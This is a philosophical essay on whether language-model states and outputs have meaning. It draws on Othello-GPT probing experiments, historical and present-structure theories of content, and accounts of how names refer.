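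In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5 D6 C3, and the researchers gave the network neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorization does not explain this, because the rate rose only to 0.02 percent when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

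To find out how the network did this, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a fact off a network's activations. Their best probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes trained on an untrained network. On its own, this shows only that the information is present in the activations, because a sufficiently powerful probe might work out the board from a record of the moves even if the network never did.

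So Li and colleagues also changed the activations in the middle of a calculation, until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. If the network used these activations as a record of the board, it should then predict moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 cases, they counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. For 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

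Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same states. They used linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations. The probes were about 75 percent accurate at identifying whether a square was black, white or empty, but 99.6 percent accurate at identifying whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Adding a single vector to the activations in each layer was now enough to change a disc's owner. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change.

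Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's color from its owner, so the activations carry both kinds of information. But the network uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours", which directly affects which moves are legal. On Shea's theory, the state would therefore represent that the disc belongs to the player about to move, not that it is black. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 post that the contents of a network's states may be partly alien to human concepts. This is a mild example, since the first researchers looked for black and white rather than for this distinction.

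Later work mostly confirmed these findings, with some complications. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. However, Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often identifies the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board, perhaps because a shortcut is enough when few squares are empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report a study by Vafa and colleagues in which models did well on the usual tests, although their internal models varied in coherence.

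None of these experiments tests the historical part of the argument. An intervention on a finished network would have the same result however the network had acquired its weights. The experiments show that Othello-GPT has states that match the board and that it uses them. A historical theorist adds that training produced these states because matching the board helped the network predict moves. This is very plausible here, because the researchers know exactly what the network learned from.

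It is less clear how far the Othello example extends. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. Nobody played the 20 million games on a physical board. The moves in a transcript also completely determine the position, so a transcript cannot be wrong about its board in the way that ordinary writing is often wrong about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and claim only that pre-training can supply such contents in limited domains.

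### Word statistics, human beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same family of theories but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of pre-trained language models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together and how often, and that fine-tuning redirects these states toward human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's ratings of a model's outputs. The paper adds that a system can deal competently with the world, and even understand things, without states that are directed at the world.

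Othello-GPT is a difficult case for the claim about statistics. The network chose legal moves even when researchers gave it a position that no game could reach, so no collection of games could contain statistics about what follows that position. A record of the board explains these legal choices much better than a record of which moves tend to occur together.

The paper's conclusion is more convincing for ordinary writing. Bats can see, but many English sentences describe them as blind. A model lowers its loss by predicting "blind" in such a sentence, whether or not bats can see. On Shea's theory, the frog's state is about the fly rather than the pattern on the retina, because a snap succeeds only if there is a fly. In pre-training, a model can succeed at predicting a sentence even if the sentence is false. By the same reasoning, then, the model's state is about only what people write, or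 perhaps what they believe. The Othello games, by contrast, were randomly generated, so there were no players whose mistaken beliefs about the board could have affected the moves.

One could extend this argument to post-training. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so if they are wrong about bats, the model learns their mistake. Perhaps, then, its states represent what raters believe. But similar reasoning would give an implausible result for animals. The animal in Shea's peanut example learns through a reward signal in its own brain, and a convincing fake peanut might set off that signal too. If states represented only what directly determines the reward, the animal's state would represent a coming reward signal and not a peanut.

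Historical theorists can avoid this result by pointing out that evolution gave the reward system the function of responding to food. Raters are somewhat similar because their task is to respond to accuracy, although an employer rather than evolution gave them that task. A theorist who thinks the animal's state is about peanuts therefore has some reason to think the tuned model's state is about Canberra. This defense does not help the argument from pre-training, because the pre-training loss was not designed to favor true sentences over false ones.

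### Does the model only borrow its connection with the world?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the comparison with animals. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the standard of success comes from the frog's own interactions with flies. With a language model, a rater compares an answer with his or her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar answers more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model has no connection of its own with the world, only one derived from the raters.

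This conclusion combines the complaint that a model's standard of success comes from someone else with the complaint that the model never encounters the things it writes about. The example of a sniffer dog helps separate them. The dog learns to respond to explosives because a handler who knows where they are rewards it with a ball or food. Finding explosives does nothing for the dog apart from the reward, and the standard of success is the handler's. Even so, few people would deny that the trained dog's state is about explosives, or at least about their smell. A state can therefore have content even if the standard of success comes from someone else. But the dog does smell the explosives, so the example doesn't answer the second complaint.

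Cojocariu grants that real fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but also objects that no present fire controls the model's states. By contrast, a frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly goes away. To illustrate the objection, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon associate "outside" with lethal vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Its associations change only when someone trains it on what the settlers write.

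A historical theorist can accept all of this. On Millikan's theory, a frog in a laboratory still has states about food, even if it only ever sees pellets there. In the same way, the model's states might still be about conditions on Earth, and they would be wrong about Mars. But a state must have content to be wrong. A settler can also type that there is a dust storm outside, and the model's states will then respond indirectly, through the prompt, to the current weather on Mars.

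Cojocariu also compares a language model's states with an AI-generated picture of a cat, which looks like a photograph but, in Cojocariu's view, involves no contact with any cat. However, image generators learn from photographs, many of which show real cats, so the picture has the same kind of distant causes as a language model's states, even though no particular cat posed for it. Some of the disagreement is about what grounding requires. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding through experience before they have any language, so neither text nor ratings could supply it. This is a stricter requirement than having content in the sense of being correct or incorrect about something.

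Both sides agree that a camera or a robot body is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps for a robot. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so on their account the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. It would add something if the robot's successes and failures changed the model's weights.

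### One state under three training signals

Suppose a language model helps people write programs, and a certain pattern of activations, R, usually appears when a list of numbers in the program is in ascending order. R makes the model more likely to write a binary search, which finds a number quickly by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. This works reliably only if the list is in order. Now suppose a program contains the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, and a comment above it wrongly describes it as sorted. The comment triggers R. Whether R is mistaken depends on what it represents.

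In pre-training, the model succeeds when it gives a high probability to what the programmer wrote next. If the programmer trusted the comment and wrote a binary search, R helped the model succeed. Suppose the training data contains 100 programs in which the programmer treated a list as sorted, and the list was actually sorted in 97 of them. A state that matches the programmer's opinion helps in all 100 cases, while a state that matches the actual order helps in only 97. Training will favor the first state wherever the text gives some sign of the difference. On a historical theory, R then probably represents that the programmer takes the list to be sorted, which is true here, so R is not mistaken.

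When the reward comes from human approval, an answer succeeds if the rater prefers it. A rater who reads the program quickly and trusts the comment may prefer the binary search, but one who runs the program may find that it doesn't work. The reward depends on whether the list is in order only as far as raters check. If content is determined only by what earns the reward, R represents something like what raters will accept, and it is correct when the hasty rater approves. If the raters' task also helps determine content, R represents that the list is in order, and both R and the hasty rater are wrong.

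With automatic checks, success means that the program passes its tests when a computer runs it, whatever the programmer or a rater believes. Suppose a test searches the list for 2. The binary search looks at 9 in the middle and moves left, because 2 is smaller. It then looks at 7, moves left again and runs out of list, so it wrongly reports that 2 is missing and the test fails. Over many tests like this one, R contributes to success reliably only when the list really is in order. This gives a historical theorist good reason to say that R represents the order of the list and that the comment has misled the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point in their 2026 post about robots that learn from the results of their actions, since this training keeps some states because they help bring about a result in the world.

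Tests can also be too easy. A search for 9 succeeds at once because 9 is in the middle, so a faulty program could pass if that were its only test. Someone also has to write the tests, and if an expected answer is wrong, a wrong program would be rewarded. Automatic checks are most informative for things that a machine can work out or try, such as programs, sums and moves in a game. To check an answer about the capital of Australia, a computer usually has to compare it with a stored answer, which records what somebody believed.

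A single model may go through all three kinds of training, and R would then have three histories. Theorists who count only recent selection may have to say that R's content changed during post-training, from the programmer's opinion to the order of the list, even if the pattern of activations stayed almost the same.

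## Content inherited from speakers and designers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who taught Alexander the Great, and it answers "Aristotle". The theories of selection concern the states inside the network that led to this answer. What the word on the screen refers to is a separate question, because words can be meaningful even if nothing in the device that printed them is about anything. A photocopy of a letter mentions the same people as the letter, but no part of the photocopier represents them. Likewise, the name in the chatbot's answer might refer to the philosopher because of the name's own history, whatever training selected the network's states for.

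### How a name keeps its bearer

An older theory explains reference by what speakers know. In the philosopher John Searle's version, a name stands for a loose set of descriptions and refers to whoever fits enough of them. Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* illustrates this with "Aristotle", whose descriptions might include the teacher of Alexander, the most famous philosopher from Stagira and the author of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone without knowing anything that is true only of that person. For example, someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is still referring to Einstein, even though the belief is false.

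Kripke proposed that a name begins with a kind of baptism and then spreads through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people pick it up from the friends, each intending to refer to the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Later speakers therefore refer to that person even if they don't remember where they got the name. The intention matters because someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible* that you could know everything that ever happened to a speaker and still not know whom the speaker is referring to, since the chain may be older than the speaker. Kripke's account is a form of historical externalism that doesn't require selection. "Aristotle" refers to a man born about 2,400 years ago because the chain leads back to him,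 and nothing had to survive or spread because it was useful.

### Training as a link in the chain

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that language models can join such chains even if they have no mental states and so no intentions. The argument concerns what the words in an output refer to, not whether the model itself refers to anything. Koch distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so later use can hardly require a new intention to follow other speakers. It requires only that the speaker has not decided to use the name differently, and a system without intentions has made no such decision.

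Learning a name is more demanding, because something has to make the new speaker's uses continue the old ones. In people this is an intention, and in a language model, according to Koch, it is pre-training, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them. Such training excludes the cases Kripke's condition was meant to exclude, such as someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. The chatbot's "Aristotle" then refers to Aristotle because chains of earlier uses connect the people who wrote the texts to him. If a novelist had made him up and later readers had mistaken the novel for history, the chatbot's "Aristotle" would not refer to any real person. Koch extends the argument to words that people could introduce by pointing at samples, such as "water" and "gold", and to words for social kinds, such as "money".

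Wheeler objects that training only extracts data about which words follow which, without using the texts as sentences about anything, like someone counting the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what Kant was saying. Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works. These are weak evidence, since Wheeler accepts that they do not come from introspection, and one of the replies Wheeler reprints compares the effect of ChatGPT's training to a communication chain. The comparison with counting is also incomplete, because counting produces only a number, while training produces a system that goes on to write "Aristotle" where people talking about Aristotle would write it. Koch's argument depends on this continued use of the name.

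Another worry is that Koch's theory makes reference too easy. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow periods, yet has the same causal connection with its training texts as a good model. Koch can reply that this model does not use "Aristotle" as the texts do, so its training has not secured the continuity the theory requires. In another of Søgaard's examples, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The first seems to understand the language better, though both learned from the same text, which is a problem for anyone who explains understanding by causal chains. Koch, whose theory is about reference, can accept that both models' words refer to doors, just as the person who is wrong about Einstein still refers to him.

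### Adapting theories made for people

Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of reference mistake human habits for general requirements. They propose removing the features peculiar to people, such as pointing at a baby when naming it, and keeping the underlying pattern. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that classifies loan applicants. Its history includes nothing like a baptism, but programmers trained it on old cases they had labeled "high risk" or "low risk", adjusting its weights to make it agree with the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training plays the role of a baptism, so the output "high risk" refers to being high risk.

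What a network's output refers to can depend on the details of its training. Suppose a programmer means to label everyone who defaulted as high risk, but mistakenly includes three people who did not. If the output refers to whatever the labeled cases have in common, it refers to the odd property of being high risk or one of those three people. The mistakes make no difference if it instead refers to what the programmer meant by the label.

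The choice of loss may also matter. When the probability p that a network gives the correct label falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the squared error, (1 − p)², barely rises, from about 0.98 to about 1.00, but a logarithmic loss (to base 10) rises from 2 to 3. Training with the logarithmic loss therefore does more to prevent confident mistakes, and the two losses could produce networks that track slightly different properties. To choose between the possible interpretations, Cappelen and Dever recommend whichever theory of content would give the system's users the most knowledge. Their view is therefore only partly historical, because what users would learn depends on their present interests and surroundings.

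To explain how names refer, they draw on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the main source of what they associate with "Turnip", and the name comes to refer to him, although nobody meant to change it. Koch suggests that a language model's counterpart of this information is its data about which words occur near a name. Most of what surrounds "Aristotle" goes back, through many writers, to the philosopher. If the training texts had been mostly business news from the 1960s, the dominant source might have been the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis.

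### Reference from the designers' purpose

Wheeler agrees that a model's words refer, but attributes this to the people who made the model. A thermostat that shows 70.3 degrees can display a truth without intending anything, because people designed it to show the temperature. In another example, a father and son both named Samuel share an email account, and their bank's computer sends messages to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because the general intentions of the programmers and employees are enough. Wheeler argues that designers likewise built language models to produce true sentences in response to questions, and that this purpose makes the sentences true or false. Wheeler borrows Millikan's term "proper function", but here the function comes from designers, not from selection.

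On this theory, whether a network's "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher could depend on the purpose for which the network was trained. Suppose a company trained a network on the same texts just to produce filler for testing page layouts, and did not care whether any of it was true. That network's "Aristotle" might refer to nobody, whereas on Koch's theory it would still refer to the philosopher.

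Designers have never thought about most of the names that a model can produce, so Wheeler also needs to explain how each name gets its bearer. Wheeler suggests that the model treats names as standing for detailed descriptions, much as Searle did. Kripke's objection then applies again to anyone whom the texts mostly get wrong. It might be better to rely on the designers' general wish that the model use names to refer to the same people that speakers do. But this would bring back the communication chains, with the designers supplying the intention that Kripke required of each new speaker.

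### Borrowing a public language

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod separates theories about the content of mental states from theories about the meaning of words and utterances. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model mental content, because a model could learn to predict an invented language very well even if the language's words referred to nothing. But the model's outputs might still be meaningful, since anyone who uses a language relies on a system of meanings that already exists.

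Grindrod develops this idea with Millikan's theory of public language and Evans's later account of naming practices. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer and supply information about him, from its consumers, who depend on what the producers supply. Grindrod holds that a model can use a name meaningfully but cannot be a producer. This hardly limits its use of "Aristotle", because everyone who knew him died more than two thousand years ago, and even a professor of ancient philosophy is a consumer. If the model had learned the same string of letters from a meaningless code, its use of the string would not refer to Aristotle, because there would be no naming practice for it to rely on.

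### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means a baseball bat. Most people would say her statement is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means, even though another interpretation is more natural.

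They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English, but it means footwear in Canadian English. Sita's intention settles which variety she is speaking. She need not think about this consciously, as long as a concept of the thing leads her to use the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the same for a borrowed name. A student might read on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. She can still talk about Peano because reading the page gave her a concept of him, and that concept now explains why she uses his name.

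They argue that a model has nothing of the kind. It encodes "bat" the same way whichever thing the writer meant, and it learns only to predict tokens. Its answers have "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also criticize the appeal to dominant sources. Millions of men are named Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training data, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would, on that view, be talking about the boxer.

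The claim about encoding holds only for the first step of the calculation. As Grindrod explains, later layers adjust the vector for each word to the words around it, so "bank" can have one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money. The same should be true of "Aristotle" in sentences about Alexander and about shipping. A theorist of inheritance can therefore assign each use of a name to the chain that shaped it. The model learned to write "Aristotle" after a question about Alexander from texts about the philosopher, and after a question about oil tankers from texts about Onassis. In the credit example, the name presumably comes from the customer's own message or record. Koch allows that a chatbot might pick up a name from a user in this way and keep its reference for the rest of the chat.

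Koch's argument is also the best reply to the claim that only an intention can settle which language a text is in. Intentions matter because they connect new uses of a word with old ones, and training on English texts also connects them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's comparison of language models to photocopiers. They imagine English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly write exactly what a model trained on English writes, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to what the texts mean. But a photocopier would also print the same marks from a page of English*, and they accept that photocopies are usually meaningful. They can answer that a photocopier preserves an author's whole text, while a model composes new sentences. This difference is important, but it raises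 more doubt about what whole sentences express than about whom the names in them refer to.

Their case is stronger for words whose meaning varies with the occasion. If a model wrote "Malik is quite tall" with nothing before it, the history of "tall" would not settle whether the sentence means tall for a five-year-old or tall for an adult. But they make an exception for outputs that depend on a user's prompt, and most chatbot output responds to one.

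### The same name in faulty data

These theories would differ over a mistake in preparing the training data. Suppose a faulty program swaps "Aristotle" and "Plato" throughout the texts, and the chatbot then says that Plato taught Alexander. On Koch's theory, its "Plato" probably refers to Aristotle, because the model uses the name as the altered texts do, and the people who wrote those texts were writing about Aristotle wherever "Plato" now appears. The answer would then be true, though the name would be misspelled. Evans's theory gives the same result, since Aristotle is the dominant source of what the model associates with "Plato".

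On Wheeler's theory, "Plato" refers to Plato because the designers wanted the model to produce true sentences of ordinary English. The answer is therefore false, like the reading of a broken thermostat. Grindrod's appeal to a public language suggests the same, if the model still counts as using English. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the name refers to nobody, but a reader who knows about the fault can pretend that it means Aristotle. Users would surely report the answer as an error, which is some reason to think that the designers' purpose or the public language helps determine what the name refers to, alongside the training texts.

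### Words without states, and states without words

None of these theories explains what the activations inside a network are about. Cappelen and Dever set internal states aside as a harder problem, and Koch and Grindrod argue that outputs can be meaningful without any mental content behind them. A state can also have content that it did not inherit from words. If Othello-GPT's states represent the distinction between "mine" and "yours", they cannot have inherited that content through a communication chain, because the training data had no words for the distinction. Søgaard therefore favors a mixed theory, on which names get their reference mainly from communication chains, while concepts such as colors depend more on whether the model's internal organization matches the world.

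Internal content could still matter to the dispute about outputs. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what a speaker goes on to say. If post-training gave some state the function of carrying information about Aristotle, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would allow, and that state led the model to write his name, the model would have something close to the intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. A defender of selected functions could therefore agree that meaning depends on intentions but deny that models lack them. Someone who doubts that training gives states such functions could rely on Koch's substitute for intentions or look for an account of internal content that does not depend on the past.

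## The view that present structure fixes content

On the present-structure view, a system's current organization, dispositions and surroundings fix what its states are about. Its history is evidence about that organization, and often the best evidence there is, but it does not help determine their content. Similarly, a key opens a lock because of its shape. If a locksmith cut a key for your front door, you have good reason to expect it to open that door, but a scrap of metal that had worn into the same shape by chance would open it too.

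Defenders of this view can accept that selection and training produce nearly all the states that have content. They can also point out that a system's history affects its present structure. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 paired experiments on networks that had different training histories but finished on the same data. Most of the pairs came to behave alike but still differed internally, and in a stress test the difference lasted through 50,000 further updates. A defender can say that if the states of such networks differ in content, it is because their different histories gave them different internal structures. The experiments do not test the historical view, since the paired networks did not have identical weights. But they fit researchers' usual practice of examining a finished network to find out what its states represent, as was done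 with Othello-GPT.

### The causal argument

The main argument for the view concerns what content can explain. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists several critics who complain that historical theories make content epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects and explains nothing. Applied to a neural network, the argument has six steps:

1. A network's present weights and its input fix its output, apart from any random choice that the program makes among likely words.
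2. The network's past affects the output only through the present weights and the input.
3. So if two networks have the same weights and receive the same input, a difference between their pasts makes no difference to the output.
4. On a historical theory, the states of two such networks can still differ in content.
5. A difference that makes no difference to what a system does cannot help to explain what it does.
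6. So the content that historical theories describe does not explain behavior.

This would be a serious failing, because people talk about content largely to explain behavior. They say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain. If historical content cannot explain behavior, it may not be what people mean by content.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. A network whose only weight is 3 gives the same outputs regardless of how the weight reached that value. A chatbot may keep notes on earlier conversations, but it reads them as part of its input.

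Step 5 is much less secure. It resembles a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls methodological individualism, on which science should classify things by their causal powers (what they can do). The encyclopedia objects that this would exclude many real kidneys, such as those of people on dialysis, because they can no longer do what kidneys do. Biologists also use classifications that depend on the past, such as *offspring*. A defender of the principle can reply that biologists have purposes other than explaining what an organ does next. So the biological examples show that historical classifications are legitimate, but not that classification by content is historical.

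If step 5 rules out content that depends on the past, it also seems to rule out content that depends on present surroundings. Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth make the same movements in response to the same sensations, although only one of them has water around her. Ruling out both kinds of content would leave only narrow content, which depends solely on a system's internal states. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes of interpreting AI systems. An interpreter could usually replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here" and lose little.

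A defender who wants surroundings to count has a better answer, which is that surroundings affect what happens after the output. If a robot's network sends the command to turn left, the robot may go through a door in one room and hit a wall in another. Given the present weights and surroundings, the past makes no further difference to where the robot ends up. This is a good reason to treat surroundings and history differently, but it moves the discussion from a system's output to the results of that output, and historical theorists think that results are what content explains.

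### What history can explain

In a 1988 book, Dretske replies to arguments of this kind by distinguishing two sorts of cause. A triggering cause sets off a behavior, while a structuring cause explains why the system is organized so that this trigger leads to this behavior. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but an electrician's work explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

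The distinction applies to the animal that learned to reach to the right for a peanut when a light comes on. The light triggers the reach, but the animal's inner state controls the reach because that state indicated a peanut on the right in the past. For Dretske, the state's content helps explain why the animal is now organized as it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even after he stopped requiring learning for content in general, he still required it for content that can explain behavior.

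A trained network works similarly. In the earlier programming example, the state R is usually active when a list is sorted, and it leads the model to write a binary search. The weights and the prompt explain why the model writes one now. If the model was trained with automatic checks, its history explains why the weights connect R with binary searches, since programs that used them passed their tests when the lists were sorted. If a network got the same weights by luck, no such history would explain the connection. Step 5 is therefore too strong, because a system's history can be part of a true explanation of its behavior even if the system would have behaved the same way with a different history.

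This does not yet show that the history is part of the content. A present-structure theorist can accept that the connection took its shape because earlier activations of R went with ordered lists, and still say that R's content today is a separate matter. Similarly, a locksmith's plans explain a key's shape without determining which doors it opens.

Shea instead replies that content does not compete with the weights, because content explains why a system succeeds or fails, not why it produces a particular movement or string of characters. A list of the weights could in principle account for every character in a program that a model writes, but it would not make clear why the model's programs find the right number for thousands of different lists, described in all sorts of words. They do so because R matches the order of the lists. When a false comment triggers R for the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5,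 the mismatch explains why the search for 2 fails.

But this explanation doesn't seem to need the past either. The match between R and the order of the lists exists now, and it would make the programs work equally well in a network formed by chance. The past matters only if it makes a working program count as a success. Historical theorists say it does, because training rewarded working programs.

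The two replies show that the causal argument does not refute historical theories, because historical content can explain why a system has its present organization and why it does well at what it was selected to do. They do not establish that content must be historical, since a theorist who ignores the past can still explain every output and all its effects on the world. It remains unclear whether such a theorist can also say which effects are successes and which states are mistakes.

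### Content from a state's present role

Inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, hold that a state's content depends on what it does within the system. This idea fits the word "and" well. Suppose a state leads a system from two claims to a combined claim, and from the combined claim back to each of the two. It is natural to say that this state means *and*, however the system came to have it.

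Chalmers describes the methods that researchers use on neural networks in terms of two kinds of principle. Information principles tie a state's content to what the state correlates with, and use principles tie it to what the state brings about. Both seem to apply to a well-known result from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 researchers used a second network to redescribe the model's activations as a list of 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge activated one of these features, and so did pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote about the bridge constantly. The researchers did not need to know how training had produced the feature to do any of this.

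An experiment on another language model, GPT-J, shows that a state can play only part of such a role. Researchers changed some of the model's weights so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers reports that it did not mention the Eiffel Tower when a prompt began with Rome and asked for the name of a tower there. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would connect the two whichever was mentioned first. On a role theory, then, the altered state meets at most some of the conditions for having that belief's content.

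States with quite different roles can also produce similar outputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table, which stores an output for every input, can reproduce any finite function that another system computes by using representations. For example, a table with 100 entries can give the sum of any two digits without doing any arithmetic. If a language model worked entirely like this, there would be little reason to think it also represented what its training texts described, since those representations would play no part in producing its outputs. Whether a model works like this depends on its present organization, so the present-structure view does not need to appeal to history on this point.

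Role theories have more difficulty determining a single content. Someone can infer that A is older than C because A is older than B and B is older than C, but the same inference works with "taller" or "heavier". A theory based only on relations among a system's own states cannot distinguish these contents. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the suggestion that such relations could give a language model's outputs their meaning. Chalmers observes that use theories often leave contents indeterminate, while information theories work better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

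Even a combined theory has to allow for error. Other bridges can activate the Golden Gate feature. This activation could be a mistake, or the feature could represent a wider class of bridges. A full description of when the feature is active and what it does will not settle which is right. Similarly, a stopped heart is no longer disposed to pump blood, so anyone who equates its function with its current dispositions has trouble explaining why it is malfunctioning. Some role theorists therefore appeal to a state's normal role, but they then need to explain, without mentioning the past, what makes a role normal.

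### Functions defined by present benefits

In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes that a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and passing on its genes. The part's ancestry is irrelevant. A stopped heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help the organism, and it is malfunctioning because it isn't pumping.

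Nanay's theory has to limit which possibilities count. In some remote possibility, wiggling your ears would kill any approaching predator, which would help you, but killing predators is not what ears are for. Nanay therefore counts only possibilities fairly close to the actual world, and says that how close depends on what someone is trying to explain. This makes functions, and so contents, depend partly on the explainer's interests. Hundertmark doubts that a theory meant to account for minds can rely on such interests.

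Nanay also objects that historical accounts of function look circular. To find out what a heart is for, a historical theorist looks at what earlier hearts did, and so must already know which things are hearts. But biologists mostly define hearts by their function. Defenders reply that one can first trace a line of descent and then divide it at the points where selection for some effect began or stopped. This appears to avoid the circularity, because neither step requires knowing what the heart is for.

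Nanay applies the theory only to the states that directly guide action. To pick up a cup, you need to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is. A state represents one of these properties if carrying information about it would contribute to your fitness. Catching a hand grenade that someone throws at you seems to be a counterexample, because you represent its position correctly and die as a result. Nanay replies that in nearby possibilities the same information would have helped you duck.

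The philosopher Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, as when a body keeps its temperature steady. On this theory, a state has the function of matching some condition if the system tends to change the state when it does not match. This idea suits language models that check their own work. Suppose the model that relied on the false comment rechecks the list after its program fails and stops treating it as sorted. Its tendency to do this would be a present fact that makes the earlier activation of R a mistake. But a model may also give up a correct answer because a user objects to it, so something besides the tendency to change has to determine which changes are corrections.

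Hundertmark presents a dilemma for all such theories, based on how dispositions work. A sugar cube in plastic wrap is still soluble, though it will not dissolve in water while wrapped. But a knight in armor is not vulnerable, because the armor counts when we ask what would happen in an attack. Nanay and Schroeder must decide whether an organism's actual circumstances count in the same way. If they do, too many states lose their content. A blindfolded man's visual states would not change to match the scene in front of him, so on Schroeder's theory they would have no content, yet people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness. An animal in a sheltered breeding program may be unable to do anything that affects its fitness. On Nanay's theory, it would have no states that guide its actions, although it plainly acts.

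The alternative is to ask what would happen under standard conditions. Hundertmark argues that these are most plausibly the conditions in which the whole system works as designed, and that how a system was designed depends on its history. If so, these theories depend on the past after all.

The first half of this dilemma is more convincing than the second. Some theorists would define standard conditions as the statistically usual ones, which requires no design. But if a disease blinded nearly everyone, blindness would become usual, and most people would still say that eyes were malfunctioning. Nobody seems to have a definition of standard conditions that avoids both history and results like this one. Artiga's *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions* makes a separate objection, that the property Nanay's theory describes is not what scientists mean by a function. This matters less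 here, because a theory of content could use the property under another name.

Neural networks do not have offspring, so a theorist would have to replace fitness with something such as usefulness to the people who run the network. R would then represent the order of the list as long as programmers used the model to write working code. If a company used a copy with the same weights to predict what careless programmers write next, R would represent the programmer's opinion in that copy. A theorist could accept that content is relative to use, but the standard of success would then come from the users' purposes, and the network's structure would no longer fix the content.

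### Structural correspondence needs a standard of success

Another way to explain content without appealing to history is to compare internal states to a map. A map of London is accurate because distances on the paper match distances in the city. More generally, a set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of outside things if the two can be paired in a way that preserves the relations within each set. Whether such a pairing exists depends only on present facts.

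In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams describes several structural correspondences in language models. Words for similar colors produce similar patterns of activation. When a prompt mentions a historical event, the model's activation along one dimension corresponds to when the event happened. These correspondences may seem to show that the models represent colors and dates.

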